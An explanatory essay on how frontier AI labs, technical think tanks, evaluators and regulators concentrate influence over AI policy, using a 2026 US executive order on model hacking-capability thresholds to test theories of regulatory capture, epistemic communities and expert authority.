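# Epistemic centralization in AI governance: how labs, technical think tanks and regulators shape AI policy

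## Which institutions shape AI policy, and what the claim of concentration says

Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) rely on technical knowledge that mostly comes from others. A few companies build the most capable systems, a few institutes and testing organisations study them, and officials draw on both groups when they decide what to regulate. Epistemic centralization is the concentration of power over which knowledge counts in policy in a few institutions. That power covers judgments about what AI can do, which of its risks matter and which policies would work. The phrase is not an established technical term, and many writers speak instead of corporate power or of regulatory capture, meaning a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence.

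### A threshold for a model that few people have examined

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its new model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, recounts how the announcement led to an executive order on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal departments to build a classified set of tests for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may volunteer a model still under development, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other selected partners receive it.

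If the threshold is too high, dangerous models escape review, and if it is too low, reviewers spend time on harmless ones. To set it well, the director needs to know what unreleased models can do and whether a poor test score reflects a weak model or a weak test. The developer trained the model and has watched it succeed and fail, while the government has a few weeks and whatever access the developer grants. Officials can question the developer, hire a former employee, or turn to an outside tester, but all three options rely on a small number of people, and outside testers usually need the developer's permission to examine the model.

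Secrecy further limits who can check these decisions. The developer knows the most about its model, but an intelligence agency, the NSA, decides what makes it dangerous enough to review. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets this standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside party with the right expertise can catch an error. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks used to test models.

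### What knowledge each stage of policy needs

Policy starts when someone names a problem. That takes enough technical understanding to notice a new capability and enough standing to make officials care. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that in fast-moving technology, people need technical fluency even to ask meaningful questions. The choice of problem also determines whose knowledge will be useful later. According to the Center for American Progress's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report covers misuse, malfunctions and wider social effects such as mass job losses. The order's threshold measures one ability, relevant mainly to misuse, so whatever a trade union may know about job losses has no bearing on whether a model crosses the NSA's threshold.

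Drafting a policy means turning a problem into definitions, deadlines and duties, which takes legal skill and a sense of what developers can practically do. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order left the details to a voluntary framework, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft of it, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Developers of open-source models, which anyone may download and run, largely missed the preview, Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October,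 when Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

At the consultation stage, officials need to learn about costs, conflicts with other laws, and harms to people outside the drafting process that the drafters missed. US agencies that make binding rules must generally publish a proposal, invite written comments from anyone and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and used a language model to extract the sources each commenter cited. When comments were of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence overall than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups (such as unions and rights groups) supplied significantly more research and legal sources.

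That result counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in this channel. But the researchers left out 10,452 short comments, four-fifths of them from individuals, and any reports that commenters had attached. They also measured what people sent in, which may differ from what officials used. Companies have other ways to reach officials, too. When Senator Chuck Schumer held a closed-door summit on AI regulation in September 2023, thirteen of the 22 reported attendees were technology chief executives, according to the Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*.

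A rule that requires testing needs standards that specify which test to use, under what conditions, and what score counts as a pass. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how much discretion test designers have. They choose which capabilities to measure, how to weight them, how hard to make the tasks and when to retire the test. Labs have that discretion to themselves in their own safety policies. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes, they write the commitments, define the risks and select the criteria.

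To enforce a rule, a regulator has to know what a company did, which requires records, incident reports and staff who can interpret them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, on the ground that they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies verify their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this approach as a way to avoid choosing between early rules, which may entrench bad policy, and late ones, which may leave people exposed. Verification gives the state some independence from the companies' account if it has staff who can do the work. Even then, SB 53 gives California reports about a model but no authority over its release.

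### The institutions and what each controls

Frontier labs train and control the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in the United States, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also developing frontier models, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete from abroad. Investors control the money for training, and some also own the computing power. Microsoft, for example, is both a partner of OpenAI and one of the largest cloud companies. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, records a recurring concern among experts that a few companies and countries control most of the computing infrastructure, talent and data that frontier AI requires.

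Technical think tanks supply governments with analysis and policy proposals. Their main asset is staff who understand the technology and have time to write about law. Their funders influence which questions those staff work on. *Trust but Verify* had thirteen writers, who came from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the research institute GovAI, universities and other organisations. Its author notes show that by the time it appeared, two had moved to the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, one to Anthropic and one to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. A member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI. These moves show that institutions with different formal roles draw on the same small pool of people, though they don't show that the analysis is biased.

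Evaluators are organisations that test models for capabilities or risks. They control test methods and skilled testers, but most depend on developers for access to models. A staff member at Transluce, one such evaluator, co-wrote *Trust but Verify*. *The Benchmark Ceiling* finds that most of the organisations behind the leading tests are tied to the systems they assess through employment, funding or access.

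Government AI institutes do similar work with public money. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes with approval that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before release since 2024. In May 2026 the government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But testers who work by agreement can lose their access. In September 2026 Kelly relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

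Unlike CAISI, regulators have the legal authority to compel compliance. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Newsday reported that when the department lifted the ban some weeks later, Anthropic made Fable 5 widely available again but could restore Mythos 5 only to government-approved US organisations.

Standards bodies write the detailed specifications that laws leave open. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the main public one in the United States, and it has technical authority but no power to punish. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the order's "trusted partners", the organisations that receive covered models early, because none are public. Companies also set standards among themselves. Myers West argued in *Concentrated Industry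 Power Is Shaping AI* in early 2024 that firms had exploited the lack of global coordination to create their own standard-setting forums, which then became the real centre of industry governance.

### Market logic and technocratic logic

These institutions use two kinds of reasoning in their policy documents. Market logic means judging AI policy by growth, investment, competition and national competitiveness. Section 1 of the June order, for example, credits America's lead in AI to talent, innovation and a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Technocratic logic means treating AI policy as a problem for specialists to solve by measurement, testing and technical standards. The benchmarking process and threshold in Section 3 of the same order are examples.

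Market logic and technocratic logic fit together easily. Market logic limits how far the government may go, so the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence for new models. Within that limit, technocratic logic leaves decisions to the people who can run the tests. Voluntary arrangements satisfy both, and on 29 September six companies signed another, the White House accord described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Neither logic is foolish, since competitiveness matters and somebody has to measure hacking ability. But people who want to argue about whether a technology is desirable, or who should bear its risks, find it hard to take part because they have no growth figures or test scores to offer.

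### Three separate claims

Critics of epistemic centralization often fail to separate three claims that each need their own evidence: that influence is concentrated, that the concentration changes decisions, and that the changes harm the public.

To establish concentration, a researcher has to count who attended the meetings, whose work officials cited and who could examine the model, then compare that group with everyone who had something relevant to contribute. Some of this information is public for the June framework. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would see the details, which left other companies, researchers and allied governments guessing. However, a White House official said that the administration was talking to "many more" firms than the three that commented on the draft. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) goes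 further, arguing that frontier AI has no single centre of control because no organisation controls the whole chain from computing power through models to their use. This is a good objection to the claim that one institution dominates, but a much weaker objection to the claim that a few institutions share the power.

An effect on decisions is harder to show, because it requires knowing what officials would otherwise have done. Officials had originally planned a 90-day review period in the order, and press reports described the cut to 30 days as critical to calming industry's doubts, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. The cut may reflect industry's influence, but some officials may have wanted a shorter period for their own reasons, and only drafts, dates and a record of who asked for what could separate the explanations. Tran and colleagues repeat the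 political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. Citations don't prove influence either. In one study they describe, covering 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research they review finds that businesses have disproportionate influence over final rules, so the general evidence is mixed.

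Showing that the public was harmed requires comparing outcomes and having a standard by which to judge them. That standard is disputed. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* finds no universal definition of the public interest beyond the idea that it is more than any private one. If industry pressure did shorten the review, the public could be worse or better off. It is worse off if serious flaws take longer than 30 days to find and do more damage than a delay would, and better off if 30 days is enough and the earlier release helps defenders fix their software. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists a review too short to find the risks among the order's possible gaps, but the tests are classified, so outsiders cannot easily check. Industry influence can also improve a rule, since an agency that ignored the developers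 altogether might well set a worse threshold.

### Critics who disagree about who is in charge

Critics of concentrated influence blame different actors. Myers West sees companies using their economic power to keep policy from disturbing their business. The Oxford Political Review essay adds that technology firms ask Congress for regulation while fighting it through lobbying and in the courts, so a chief executive's call for oversight is little evidence that the company wants it.

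Others see safety-minded groups imposing regulation. In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and blamed the company for a wave of state laws. On this view, the experts who warn of catastrophe have too much influence, which hurts smaller companies. The James Madison Institute is less concerned with motives and predicts that a regulatory choke point, however well meant, will become a tool of political power.

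The Center for American Progress argues that this has already happened. It says the June restrictions on Anthropic turned a voluntary framework into licensing in all but name, and it points out that two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Just Security's essay places the state and the leading firms on the same side, because the White House gains control over who gets new models and the firms gain protection from competitors.

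In June, a government department restricted one company's best models and another company held back a launch, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the labs simply dictate policy. The opposite view also fits poorly, because although the government had the legal power to act against Mythos, it took up the problem after Anthropic had announced what the model could do.

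## How expertise becomes influence: the theories

Anthropic could warn that Mythos had dangerous abilities, but only the government could issue an order about it. Several theories explain how experts influence officials with legal power. The theories differ on why officials listen, and therefore on what an investigator should expect to find.

### Regulatory capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. He wanted to explain why governments so often regulate industries in ways that cost the public money. Many economists at the time assumed that regulation existed to protect the public. Later writers called his idea "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never used the phrase.

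Stigler begins with the power to coerce, which governments have and companies lack. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Subsidies would draw newcomers into the industry to share the money, a problem that control over entry avoids. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

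Voters put up with this because each policy costs them little, and learning about all of them would take more time than it is worth. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise easily and offer political parties the votes and money they need. ProMarket (2021), a magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

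Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the leading labs will favour licences and testing duties that they can meet and newcomers can't. But Stigler expected organised customers to resist such rules, and he found that occupations whose members mostly worked for businesses were less likely to have won licensing laws. AI labs' customers include large companies, which can organise. Stigler also found that politics tends to favour an industry's small firms more than the market would. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. A rule that helps AI start-ups could therefore still be capture in Stigler's sense.

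Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads specialised in long hauls that trucks could not yet compete for, and where the roads were better. The first two findings fit the interests of farmers and railroads, but better roads are also a reason to allow heavier trucks in the public interest. His statistics on when states began to license occupations were weaker, and he acknowledged that more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a softer version of the theory by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. Drug-safety testing, for example, costs a small company proportionally more than a large one.

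Later writers noticed that an industry may prefer weak regulation to strict regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this "corrosive" capture. They quote an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advising a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". If this model holds for AI, companies will want voluntary commitments and reporting duties without penalties. Together, the two models let a critic attribute almost any rule to capture, since strict rules can be described as barriers to entry and lax ones as corrosive.

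Information capture influences officials' decisions by shaping what they know. A company can draw attention to one problem and away from another, publish its good test results and hold back the bad ones, or send a regulator's small staff more documents than it can review. Honest and competent officials may then still decide badly. *Citizen Knowledge* (Herzog, 2024) retells how the tobacco industry delayed regulation for decades by paying the few scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer, setting up think tanks and sending booklets to thousands of doctors. Wei and colleagues heard about similar channels in interviews on AI policy, and *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) classifies them.

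Cultural capture happens when regulators take on an industry's outlook because they admire its people, move in the same circles or think of themselves as the same kind of person. It requires neither payment nor skewed evidence. James Kwak, whom Engstrom (2013) cites, saw this in financial regulation. It is subtler than the classic kind of capture, which Engstrom describes as structural because some groups organise more easily than others and so keep winning. If cultural capture happens in AI policy, officials' views should follow their social ties even where they have nothing to gain, and officials from other backgrounds should reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

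Carpenter and Moss think that critics diagnose capture far too readily. Their demanding test requires a critic to define the public interest in terms that others could show to be mistaken, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause much of it. Intent is hard to prove, and harder still if technology firms often seem to hide the scale and nature of their influence, as Black, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that statutes can serve as a standard for the public interest. That works less well for frontier AI in the United States, where the main federal instrument is an executive order and Congress has given little guidance that policy could depart from.

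Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where the rule still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is common. People who lose a policy fight also have a reason to blame capture. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, used data on 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents to argue that losers and winners often apply the label differently.

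### Experts whom officials need

The political scientist Peter Haas gave a more favourable account in *Introduction* (1992), which opened a journal issue on experts in world politics. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy project.

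Such a community gains influence because officials are uncertain. In the 1980s governments had to respond to a suspected threat to the ozone layer. Officials could not work out what their countries should want until experts explained what was damaging it and what the consequences would be. That explanation shaped the options officials chose from. Some experts then took posts in ministries and international organisations, where their way of seeing the problem became routine.

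If Haas is right, experts should have the most influence when officials are unsure and the experts agree. Countries that consult the same network should also adopt similar policies, even when their industries want different things. Haas and his fellow contributors looked for these patterns by comparing countries with and without an active network. One of their studies, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, concluded that experts could agree only on matters away from the main political fights.

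People who work on catastrophic risks from AI in many ways resemble an epistemic community. They tend to believe that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, they trust structured tests, and they propose thresholds and testing before release. But researchers who study discrimination or working conditions also share beliefs and methods, and Haas's theory doesn't explain which group officials will consult first. Many AI experts also work for companies with a stake in the outcome, which makes it harder to tell consensus from capture. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research on epistemic communities had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, so that research offers little help in understanding a network that also includes lawyers, company staff and philanthropic funders.

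Haas accepts that shared beliefs may have serious unforeseen consequences even when people hold them for the common good, and cites work on the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War as an example.

### Problems, solutions and moments

According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), early research on how issues reach governments began as a challenge to models in which policy moves through orderly stages. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed in the 1980s that three separate processes, or "streams", run at the same time. In the problem stream, people argue about what is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the national mood. Policy changes when the streams meet in a brief "policy window", often after a shocking event.

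Someone usually has to join the streams. In *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?*, Mintrom describes policy entrepreneurs as energetic people who work with others in and around government to promote new policies. They succeed partly by having a solution ready when a policy window opens.

The June order fits this account well. Mythos supplied the problem, the government's existing testing programme supplied a partial solution, and the White House wanted to act on security without adding much regulation. The order almost failed politically when Trump rejected the May draft. Kingdon's framework explains why the order came in June 2026 rather than a year earlier. It is less useful for predicting an order's contents, because almost any outcome looks like a meeting of streams in hindsight.

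Kingdon thought of the streams as largely independent. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh argue in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (2025) that the largest technology companies now act in all of them. The companies hire researchers, pay for academic work and own platforms where people learn about problems. They sell governments ready-made technical solutions, which makes those solutions easier to choose. They also lobby and hire former officials. Khanal and colleagues conclude that the streams lose their independence and private companies gain power.

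A later article, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026), coins a name for such companies. A super policy entrepreneur is prominent in every stream, at every stage from agenda-setting to evaluation, and across many areas of policy at once. An oil company lobbies mostly about energy, while Microsoft or Alphabet has business in health, education, defence and many other areas. In an August 2026 feature by the National University of Singapore, Taeihagh said the researchers had expected more clashes between companies and governments but found the two moving towards "symbiosis" as governments came to rely on AI tools.

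Khanal and colleagues' argument is more convincing about concentration than about effects. A company can be present at every stage and still lose, and they describe the super policy entrepreneur as an ideal type whose effects depend on institutions and politics. Cases where the companies worked in all three streams and failed would be a useful test. If such cases are common, broad involvement matters less than it seems.

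### Who counts as an expert

Capture theory and Haas's theory both assume that some people are experts. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, asked how a society decides who they are. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), she compared the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany. She found that each country had its own habits for testing claims to knowledge, which she called civic epistemologies. Americans tended to trust numbers that had survived open argument between opponents. The British relied more on individuals with a record of public service, and Germans on committees of representatives from recognised institutions.

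When officials face a contested risk, they turn to the people and methods their country already treats as credible. Those people then draw a line between technical matters, which they decide, and political ones, which they leave to others. That line is open to dispute, because deciding how much hacking ability is too much for an AI model requires judging what risk is acceptable. Once the decision counts as technical, outsiders lose their standing to object. Jasanoff's work predicts that the same evidence will persuade officials in one country and not in another, and that much of the conflict will be over who sits on expert panels and what those panels may discuss.

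In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two wrongs done to people whose knowledge is left out. Testimonial injustice occurs when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice, as may happen when officials dismiss a content moderator's account of the work as anecdote. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack shared concepts for an experience and so struggle to explain it even to themselves, as women did with sexual harassment before the term existed. Workers who sense that software is managing them unfairly, but have no accepted term for the harm, may be in the same position.

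Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, apply these ideas to people who form close attachments to chatbots. OpenAI's decision to retire its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many objected that they had lost something they valued, and commentators treated their complaints as proof of unhealthy dependence. Disputing that diagnosis then counts as further evidence for it. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that chatbots can do real harm, and some of the users may well have been dependent. But they object that institutions assumed dependence before showing it.

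In Fricker's theory, an official who discounts a claim because the speaker lacks relevant knowledge does no injustice. To test for prejudice, a researcher could attribute the same statement to a lab employee or to a warehouse worker who is equally well placed to know, and see whether officials trust it more from the lab employee.

### An illustration: why twenty advisers may be worth two

Suppose that a minister asks *n* advisers how many days testers need to find the serious flaws in a new model, and averages their answers. None of them leans high or low on the whole, but each makes errors with variance σ². Any two advisers' errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* fully independent advisers would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal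 shows how many independent advisers the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 20 advisers and a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 1.9. Doubling the group to 40 raises it only to 1.95, and it can't exceed 2 however many advisers are added. Each adviser's error has a private part and a part that the whole group shares, perhaps because they trained together or rely on the same tests. Averaging cancels only the private parts, and with 20 advisers it has already cancelled nearly all of that error.

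Adding one equally skilled adviser whose errors are unrelated to the others' helps far more than adding the second twenty. If the minister weights the answers by how much independent information they carry, the newcomer raises the group's worth from 1.9 independent advisers to 2.9, but this requires giving the newcomer about a third of the total weight. If the newcomer gets one vote in 21, the group's worth rises only to about 2.1. Inviting an outsider to a meeting therefore achieves little unless the others give the outsider's view extra weight.

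The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that advisers are equally skilled and honest. A newcomer whose error variance was ten times larger would add only 0.1, though that is still about twice as much as the second twenty insiders add. If every adviser skews the answer to suit an employer, averaging preserves the whole distortion. The formula also applies only to questions with a right answer, such as how long a test takes. Advisers who share values may agree about how much risk the public should bear, but there is no true figure to measure their errors against. Nobody can infer *r* from the fact that advisers agree, since they may agree because they are right.

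### The case for concentrated expertise

Defenders of the present arrangement can accept the formula and still prefer skilled insiders. Few people have trained a frontier model or know how a safety test can mislead, so an agency that keeps them at a distance may write rules that miss the danger or that nobody can follow. In the formal model in *Regulatory capture and quality*, information from industry sways regulators but also improves their rules, so an agency immune to all influence would not generally be best. Some decisions also need a single answer, because a dangerous model does not become safer when many bodies apply different thresholds to it.

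Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* criticises the main alternative, which is to move authority from companies and regulators to affected communities. The institute, which runs fellowships and funds AI prototypes, asks who would define the community and how to weigh one community against another. It argues that the people who attend participatory sessions are mostly "activists, academics, and professionals in the participation industry", so an organised minority can capture a local assembly as easily as a national agency. Community-run AI would also need computing power, common standards and someone to settle disputes, which voluntary agreement can't supply. Relying on small models might also mean forgoing public benefits such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

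Much of this is right, but scarce knowledge is a stronger reason to consult the people who have it than to let them decide what the problem is. Herzog points out that good social policy draws on both statistics and the testimony of the people affected. Developers also create some of the scarcity by choosing who may examine an unreleased model. The worry about organised minorities applies at least as much to the labs, which are fewer, richer and better organised than any residents' assembly. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* argues that AI expertise circulates mainly in elite, urban circles and that the industry uses its control over information to keep its power.

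Cosmos Institute doesn't defend the labs' dominance either. It wants professional bodies, insurers, universities and public purchasers to set their own terms for using AI, with governments coordinating on a few matters such as the security of frontier models. Oncologists learn what AI does in cancer care by using it, and no central regulator could know this in advance. The proposal's weakness is that Stigler gave professional licensing as one of his examples of groups using the state to keep out competition. Doctors might reject a tool because it harms patients or because it threatens their fees. Spreading authority wouldn't prevent capture, but a company would have to win over several bodies instead of one.

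The defence of concentrated expertise is therefore strongest for measurement, such as designing a hacking test, and much weaker for deciding which harms to test for and how much risk is acceptable.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A rule that suits the leading labs could come from capture, honest agreement among experts, open competition between interests or a state that wanted the same thing. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2013) points out that the public's interest and the industry's sometimes coincide, so a rule that matches industry's wishes is weak evidence of capture. Cases where the groups want different things are more informative.

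| Explanation | When policy changes | When independent experts and leading companies disagree | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | After companies press for it, without new evidence that justifies it | Officials side with the companies | Companies press hard and repeatedly lose |
| Expert consensus | After new findings, or after experts reach agreement | Officials side with the experts, even at a cost to the companies | Officials ignore agreed findings that companies dislike |
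| Pluralist competition | When coalitions gain or lose strength | The result varies with the allies each side can find | The same few groups win on every issue |
| State dominance | When leaders' aims change, even if the advice stays the same | Officials choose whatever serves the state's aims | Companies or experts regularly block what leaders want |

Texas Politics, a University of Texas teaching site, explains that capture theory predicts a single interest will dominate each agency and face little competition. Pluralists expect several interests to compete, so a researcher has to study the interests that lose as well as those that win. State dominance is hard to isolate because governments depend on the companies they command. *Infrastructural Capture*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that the American state increasingly relies on the systems of a few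 technology firms to carry out essential functions. A government that can bar a model from sale may still hesitate to offend the firm that runs its computers.

Each theory would need different evidence to explain why the June order's review period was cut from 90 days to 30. If the explanation is capture, there should be company requests for a shorter review that predate the change, and no new finding about how long tests take. If it is expert consensus, testers without ties to the companies must have advised that 30 days was enough. If it is pluralism, groups that wanted a longer review should have taken part in the negotiation and won something in return for accepting a shorter one. If the state was in charge, the White House or the NSA should have wanted a short review for its own reasons and kept to it even when the companies asked for something else.

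## Interviews, field studies and counts of who is quoted

To tell capture from honest agreement, an investigator needs to know who asked officials for what, but companies and officials keep most of those conversations private. Researchers have therefore interviewed people who work close to the process, studied how one well-connected community spreads its ideas, and searched the news for names and arguments. They can learn a good deal from these methods about who has influence, but much less about whether that influence changed a decision.

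### What policy experts described in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind. Kevin Wei, a fellow at the think tank RAND, conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. He spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and philanthropy, and four from think tanks in the EU and Britain. (One interview was with a group, so he spoke to slightly more than 17 people.) The researchers contacted nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models. The study therefore records what informed outsiders believed companies were doing. RAND also advises governments on AI, so a study of concentrated expertise would need to examine RAND too.

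Wei first asked what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted from it. He then showed interviewees a table of ways in which industries influence policy, drawn from research on other industries, and asked which mattered most in AI. They could add others. The six most common answers were these:

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
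| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies argue that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power steer university research |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be close to fashionable chief executives |
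| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |

These figures count the interviews that treated a channel as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The prepared table may have prompted people to mention channels they wouldn't have raised themselves. But the interviewees didn't agree to everything on it, since only one mentioned information overload and only one mentioned companies obstructing procedures. None thought that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described in finance, which counts against one form of cultural capture, at least in early 2024.

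Interviewees gave different examples of agenda-setting. An AI ethics researcher said that developers keep attention on generated text and images, so that police, military and surveillance uses go unexamined. A British policy expert described company workshops for policymakers on which harms are most important. A think tank executive said that companies' own safety policies and voluntary commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that such commitments can also do good.

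The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics: "on their terms, it feels like you're just losing." Here technocratic logic favours whoever produces the measurements, even when all of them are accurate.

Some of the influence that interviewees described involved no misconduct. The same staffer observed that companies can support academics who already agree with them instead of paying others to change their minds. These academics may be entirely sincere, but their views reach more people because a company funded a professorship or offered a seat on an advisory board. An investigator who looks only for bribery or insincerity would miss this. The staffer also thought that extra technical expertise in congressional offices makes the most extreme forms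 of regulation less likely. This could be because better-informed staff reject bad ideas or because they have absorbed the industry's view of what is reasonable, and it is unclear from the interview which.

Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about the extent of its influence. A majority feared weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and duties that fall on the businesses using a model rather than on its developer. The outcome they feared is closer to Carpenter and Moss's corrosive capture than to Stigler's theory.

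Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two doubted it. A think tank executive said that AI developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully enough to want protection from competition, a reason that weakens as their sales grow. An economist thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The choice of interviewees may have contributed to this result, because the researchers excluded staff of any company that builds general-purpose models, and start-ups and open-source developers have the most to lose from a licensing system.

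The interviews also show why harm to the public is hard to establish. The experts named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven. Experts also named innovation, fairness and community empowerment, and a rule that served one of these goals could easily damage another.

### How the AI safety community spreads its ideas

Organised advice also comes from outside companies. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, studies the people who work on catastrophic risks from AI. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, summarised the paper's argument in a notice for a talk by Ahmed, saying that several overlapping groups had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". These groups included followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited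 resources, and of longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into these causes. She wanted to know how ideas from a small, tightly knit community reach the media and government. Her team analysed four activities through which the community produces and passes on its ideas.

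Online community-building recruits people. The paper's example is a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows web forums, takes career advice from the community and then gets a job building language models at a technology company. Forecasting estimates when AI will reach particular abilities, which makes a distant danger easier to plan for. Research papers, many posted on the same forums, turn the community's concerns into technical problems. Prize competitions pay people to work on questions the organisers choose, and can attract outsiders who don't share the underlying philosophy.

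According to Ahmed and her colleagues, these activities reinforce one another. Members then take jobs across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community a lasting voice in debates about AI. This plausibly explains how a small group comes to advise several institutions that look independent of each other.

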